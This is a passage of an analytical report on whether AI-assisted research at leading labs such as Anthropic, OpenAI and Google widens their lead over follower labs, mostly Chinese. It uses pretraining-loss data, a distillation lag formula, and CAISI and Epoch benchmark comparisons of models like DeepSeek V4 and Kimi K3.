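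At least part of the speed-up may have a simpler explanation. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration isn't just the same benefit from large-scale RL, arriving later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the 2024 part of this explanation, dating a 90% acceleration in the best score on its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were on the rise.

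If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was partly catching up with OpenAI, so its speed-up is weak evidence of how fast a leader can extend its lead. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, which is consistent with this, though METR offers other explanations, such as Anthropic's models being less tuned to benchmarks. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The disagreement is mostly about why the faster pace has continued, and the redactions matter most for that question.

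### OpenAI's faster pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own code that the models had not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17% a year.

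A leader's speedup in pretraining is worrying for followers, because they can't buy pretraining through an API. But gw thinks the break occurred because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research it had accumulated all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, in similar terms. If gw is right, some of the drop is a one-time recovery that needn't continue.

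Faster pretraining also hasn't clearly produced faster progress in what the finished models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. The piece shares Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

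### Google's contrary report

Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some components. Decrypt reported that Google's internal capability index had risen steadily and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment.

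Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic a month later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both statements could be true if AI sped up particular jobs without speeding up the whole process much, or if things changed quickly in between. The October report deserves more weight because it is a formal assessment, while the interview also promoted Google's products.

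There is good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but the cause is less certain, and nobody has shown that all the leaders are accelerating. Google has plenty of chips and its own strong models, so having both apparently doesn't guarantee a large speed-up.

### How the gap can widen without more chips

The earlier example assumed that a lab's training compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods make compute three times as effective each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Doubling that pace of progress means growing twelvefold every six months, or 144-fold a year. If training compute still grows only fourfold, the yearly gain from better methods has to rise from threefold to 36-fold.

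A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that gets each new method six months late falls further behind when methods improve faster, because the leader makes more progress during the delay. If methods improve threefold a year, the delay multiplies the tenfold compute gap by √3, or about 1.7, making the effective gap about seventeenfold. If they improve 36-fold a year, the same delay multiplies it by six, making the effective gap sixtyfold. These figures assume that capability scores track the logarithm of effective compute, so they only illustrate the mechanism.

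AI assistance could also make research depend more on compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labor and experiments matter equally:

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(research labor × experiment compute)

Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. With the same compute for experiments, this takes four to nine times as much labor, and perhaps ten times by now, because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up from internal models. Such reports are weak evidence, and METR (2026) points out that Anthropic itself recommended a great deal of caution about an earlier, roughly fourfold figure for Mythos Preview.

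By the same formula, if a leading lab and a follower had equally good research teams but the leader had ten times the compute, the leader would find better methods √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If AI running on each lab's own chips did most of the research, the leader would also have ten times the labor and would find them ten times as fast. Chips would then provide research labor as well as run experiments, so a small lab could no longer make up for a shortage of chips with talented people. Epoch AI made the general point in April, and called the gains from AI-assisted research noticeable but not yet game-changing.

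A shortage of compute for experiments could still hold the leaders back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against the strongest claims that such a shortage would prevent it, but thinks the bottleneck could still appear later. Some improvements may also emerge only at larger training scales. Such a bottleneck would slow the leader, but a lab with a tenth of the chips would probably reach it sooner.

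### Followers can use AI researchers too

Followers can also use public models for research. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to help write its internal software for developing models. If the leaders' private models are usually only weeks ahead of the public ones, followers can do research with models nearly as good as the leaders' own.

The follower can afford less of this help, though, because API prices include the developer's margin. A Chinese lab using Claude also risks losing its accounts, and Fable 5 has hidden safeguards that may make it less helpful for developing competing models. A lab can avoid these problems by running an open-weight model, but that takes chips it could have used for experiments.

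Published results spread even when the model that produced them is withheld. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the October results on 3-SAT. They did not need the unreleased models, because the companies had published the mathematics. But a lab that finds a better way to train models has much less reason to publish it.

AI could help followers most by shortening the time it takes to copy a method. In the example above, cutting the delay from six months to three would shrink the effective gap from 60-fold to about 24-fold. To bring the gap back to 17-fold, the follower would have to reproduce each new method in just under two months.

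## Does following keep a lab permanently behind the frontier?

A lab that only follows will probably stay behind, because the leaders have more compute and keep improving while it copies them. The more popular explanation, that a student model can't exceed its teacher, applies only to training by imitation alone, which hardly any lab does.

### Can a student exceed its teacher?

Kevin Xu argues in Interconnected that a distilled model can never be more capable than the model it learned from, which is the strongest form of the claim that following keeps a lab behind. Xu suggests that anyone who wants to keep a competitor behind might therefore benefit from allowing some distillation.

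The claim that following keeps a lab permanently behind the frontier is basically right for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one teacher's unfiltered answers. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so more examples and compute only bring the student closer to that point. If the teacher gets a problem wrong 30% of the time, a perfect copy will too.

The ceiling can even be lower than the teacher's real ability, since a student can only imitate the answers its developer can get. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing centers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average.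 The testers had switched off safeguards that limit what the public can get from the American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness, which is plausible because a lab that trains on an API's answers would find few working exploits to copy. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into this skill.

A teacher limits its student only when it is the student's sole source of information. Filtering adds another source. If software tests remove the wrong answers, the student no longer trains on the teacher's own distribution. For each correct answer, its target is

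target probability = teacher's probability ÷ teacher's chance of being right

and for each wrong answer the target is zero. A perfect copy of this target would solve every problem that the teacher can solve at least occasionally. The improvement over the teacher comes from the tests. Real students are far from perfect copies, though, and Guha and colleagues found no filter that clearly beat training on all the answers.

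A student trained on several teachers can also be better overall than any of them. If one teacher scores 80% in math and 60% in coding, and another scores the reverse, a student that learned each subject from the stronger teacher could score 80% in both.

Reinforcement learning (RL) probably does the most to raise the limit on a student model's performance, because it rewards the student's successful attempts even when the teacher could not have made them. This is how Thinking Machines' Inkling outscored Kimi K2.5, one of its teachers, on most of the tests they had in common.

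Lambert's example in Interconnects is Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus. Lambert thinks this was Sonnet 3.5, and that much of its quality came from distilling Opus checkpoints, saved copies of the model from various points in its training. But if the checkpoints came from a newer, unreleased Opus, Sonnet may have beaten the Opus that customers could use without beating the model it learned from. Anthropic also had chips and data that a follower lacks. Lambert concludes that a Chinese model that learned from American ones is unlikely to pass the American frontier, but that distillation doesn't rule it out.

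The bigger problem for a follower is that it learns from a model the leader has already finished. By the time the follower's own model surpasses that one, the leader usually has a better model.

### A simple model of the lag

How far behind this leaves a follower depends mainly on three numbers. The following model is only illustrative:

- k is the compute gap, so k = 10 means that the leader has ten times the follower's compute.
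- m is how many times more efficient copying makes the follower, relative to the leader. It covers both distillation and fast-following.
- g is how many times the leader's effective compute grows in a year, from more chips and better methods together.

The follower's effective compute is m/k of the leader's. The leader had that amount at some point in the past, and the lag is the time since then. If the lag is L years, then g^L = k/m, which gives

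lag in years = ln(k/m) ÷ ln(g)

| Compute gap (k) | Gain from copying (m) | Yearly growth (g) | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 6 months |
| 10 | 1 (no copying) | 10 | 12 months |
| 30 | 3 | 10 | 12 months |
| 10 | 3 | 100 | 3 months |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | none |

An m of 3 fits Epoch's weak guess that distillation saves several times the compute. In the first row, copying halves the lag. If the compute gap then triples, as in the third row, the lag returns to what it would have been at the original gap without copying.

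The lag stays the same as long as k, m and g do, so a follower can improve tenfold every year and still be six months behind. The lag disappears only if m reaches k. That is hard to achieve by copying alone, because a follower has less to learn from the leader's model as it catches up, so m probably shrinks.

A widening compute gap lengthens the lag only modestly. With tenfold yearly growth, each doubling of k adds about 3.6 months. Anthropic's compute expense rose from about 7 times MiniMax's and Zhipu's combined research spending to nearly 15 times in a year. If compute for developing models followed the same pattern, that would eventually add about four months. But if k doubled every year, the lag would keep growing by about 3.6 months a year.

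The formula also ignores the calendar. A lab can't distill a model before it has access to it, and then it has to collect the text, train on it and test the result:

lag ≥ time until the follower can use the teacher + time to train on its outputs

If the whole process takes three months, a lab will be at least three months behind on anything it learned from that teacher, no matter how efficiently it copies. With k = 10 and m = 6, for example, the formula gives a lag of 2.7 months, but the real lag would be at least three.

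### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

The same time lag can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the rate of growth. A six-month lag corresponds to 3.2 times the effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and ten times if it grows hundredfold.

The capability gap created by a given time lag seems to have grown already. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. It also found that progress became almost twice as fast in 2024. A seven-month lag therefore meant a gap of roughly 4 points before the acceleration and 8 points after it.

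The pace may have risen again. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 in November. That is a gain of 15 points in six and a half months, or about 27 a year. This estimate rests on only two models, and Epoch changed its scoring method between the two scores, though the change typically moved scores by only about a point. If the pace continued, a seven-month lag would equal about 16 points.

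In the formula, faster growth shortens the lag when k and m stay the same. So if the lag held steady while the frontier sped up, k/m must have grown. Either the leaders' compute advantage increased or copying became less effective.

### How far behind are the followers?

The US government's testing center published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May (CAISI, 2026) and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The table lists their results alongside Epoch's figures, including a cybersecurity figure from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

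| Period or release | Models | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | 4 months | CAISI |
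| October 2026 | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

The lags show no clear trend. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. That suggests some narrowing, though the ranges overlap.

The average of seven months fits the model above, but it doesn't show how much copying helps. With tenfold yearly growth, the same average could result from a tenfold compute gap with an m of 2.6 or from a 3.8-fold gap with no benefit from copying.

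Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag and CAISI's estimate of eight months both describe the spring of 2026. They come from different tests and cover different models, but any lag is also imprecise because the frontier jumps when developers release new models. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. K2.6's lag is five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first of these models to beat its score, and eight months if measured from GPT-5, which it narrowly passed. Its confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, although some of that uncertainty probably affects every model's score in the same way.

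The gap also depends on when you measure it. A lab that releases a model every six months, and is six months behind on release day, will be almost a year behind just before its next release.

A small difference in scores doesn't necessarily mean a short lag. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. On one math competition in CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 scored 96%, but CAISI put V4 eight months behind the frontier overall. When both models can solve nearly every problem, the test can't show much difference between them.

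### How CAISI corrects for easy tests

CAISI's method reduces this problem by estimating how difficult each task is. It uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing, and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates model ability and task difficulty together, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A task that every model solves provides little evidence about which model is better. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

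DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times better odds of solving a given task. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 look much closer to the frontier, level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The table compares V4 with Opus 4.6 on some of CAISI's tests.

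| Test | Questions public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition math) | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing programs) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Yes | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 63% | 46% |

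V4 trailed Opus most on the private and semi-private tests, as you would expect if DeepSeek had tuned it to public benchmarks. But it also trailed by 14 points on the public cybersecurity test, so part of the discrepancy comes from which skills DeepSeek chose to report.

GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Zhipu described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also had to use Zhipu's recommended prompt to get the model's best math scores, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it.

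Lambert observes in Interconnects that Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently and so appear somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. A good launch score brings a lesser-known company attention it would otherwise struggle to get. American labs have some of the same incentive, and a lag measured only on public tests depends on which side tunes its models more for those tests.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

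The strongest case that a follower had caught up came in July 2026, when Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and cost 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* But Moonshot acknowledged in its release post that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

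The benchmarks that the company published bear this out for Fable 5 but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 tests, but it beat Sol on 19 and Opus 4.8 on 30, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Benchmark tuning doesn't explain all of K3's success. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, rated it 1,543 on a fully private set of office tasks, second only to Fable 5 at 1,574. If these ratings work like chess ratings, Fable 5's answer would beat K3's only about 54% of the time. K3 also ranked first on a public leaderboard for building web pages.

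K3 did far worse on other tests, so a single lag can't describe how far behind it is. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level math problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Mowshowitz notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Although the score was unofficial, it is good evidence against the idea that the gap with the frontier suddenly collapsed. K3 was a large advance for Moonshot, but the trend already included large advances.

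### The gap since July

By December, the comparison looked much worse for China. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's main index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The difference in January had been four points.

Much of that increase may come from a change in the tests. K3 scored 57 on the same index in July, and Chinese models can't have become ten points worse since then. The new version of the index gives 60% of its weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agentic tasks, and Chinese models tend to be weaker on both.

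The gap grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. But the period was short and included several American launches, while Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was late. A strong Chinese release could reverse part of the increase.

Other measures still look better for the followers. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model matched an American model within 93 days on the Progress Index. It also reports that Moonshot's model is 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. A follower can catch up with a particular American model in three months and still be well behind the newest one.

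### Is the gap likely to widen?

Epoch AI concluded in April that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference. Distillation is the only shortcut that clearly favors them, and Epoch doubts that it cuts the compute they need by as much as a factor of ten. Epoch doesn't rule out a follower competing at the frontier, especially after another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

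Epoch thought the lag had stayed roughly constant because the overall compute gap had, though it had little data on total budgets. It considered the gap unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, since export controls limit Chinese labs and China can't quickly make enough advanced chips. It also quoted Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying that the gap may be "actually widening". This is more believable because the head of a Chinese lab has little commercial reason to talk down Chinese models, although the remark could also support a case for more government help.

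The evidence since April tends to support Tang. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times as many as DeepSeek. With k = 36, m = 3 and g = 10, the formula gives a lag of 13 months, well above CAISI's figure of eight months for V4. The formula is crude. Much of OpenAI's capacity also goes to serving customers, so the gap in compute for developing models is probably smaller than 36 times.

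Faster research at the leading labs, or a decision to withhold their best models, would widen the gap further.

### What if distillation stopped?

Xu expects the loss of distillation to be only a temporary setback for Chinese labs, and there are good technical reasons to think their progress would continue. A lab can sample many answers from its own model, keep the ones that pass a test, train on those and repeat. This takes more compute than starting from a frontier model's answers, but R1-Zero learned to reason without any. The lab could also pay experts to write solutions. And a lab mostly has to do the hardest parts of RL itself anyway, such as building varied environments that a model can't cheat in.

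The formula is consistent with both this view and the view that distillation matters a lot. Suppose copying gives a lab a threefold advantage, and losing distillation halves it, cutting m from 3 to 1.5. With a tenfold compute gap, the lag rises from about six months to ten. After that, the lab improves as fast as before, because g hasn't changed.

The slowdown would therefore be temporary, but the extra four-month delay would remain until the lab found another source of examples or more chips. That delay could be expensive for a company that sells its models.

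### Routes to overtaking

More compute is the most dependable way to catch up. If copying cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, a lab with a third of the leader's compute could match the leader, apart from the time it takes to train. A lab that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach a third in about three years if its compute grew sixfold a year and the leader's grew fourfold.

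Chinese labs are far from that kind of growth. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese labs can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in, but the new American rule limits renting. Epoch is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese chipmakers may have caught up.

An original breakthrough could put a follower ahead sooner, but it would have to make the follower's training more than k/m times as efficient, or 3.3 times in the example with a tenfold gap. Without copying, the breakthrough would have to make training more than ten times as efficient. Following can help a lab lead mainly by reducing the size of the breakthrough it needs.

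A follower's lead might not last long. DeepSeek took four months to match o1, and a leading lab with far more chips could presumably copy a follower's method at least as fast, particularly if the follower published it. Epoch considers single inventions of this size rare, and its one possible example, reasoning models, came from OpenAI.

A lab can also compete on price, or lead in one area without leading overall, as K3 did in building web pages. Several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many companies' models, are Chinese. Epoch AI warns that OpenRouter usage overstates Chinese models' share of the market, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter.

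DeepSeek has had a cost advantage. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an average cost per task on its main index of $0.04 for V4 and $0.32 for GLM-5.2, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Followers find it harder to keep their price advantage at the frontier. K3 cost about as much per task as GPT-5.6 Sol on that index. On the private office tasks, it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Huxiu reported that by December, GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the new index at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. A follower's model can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use if it needs many more tokens to finish a task.
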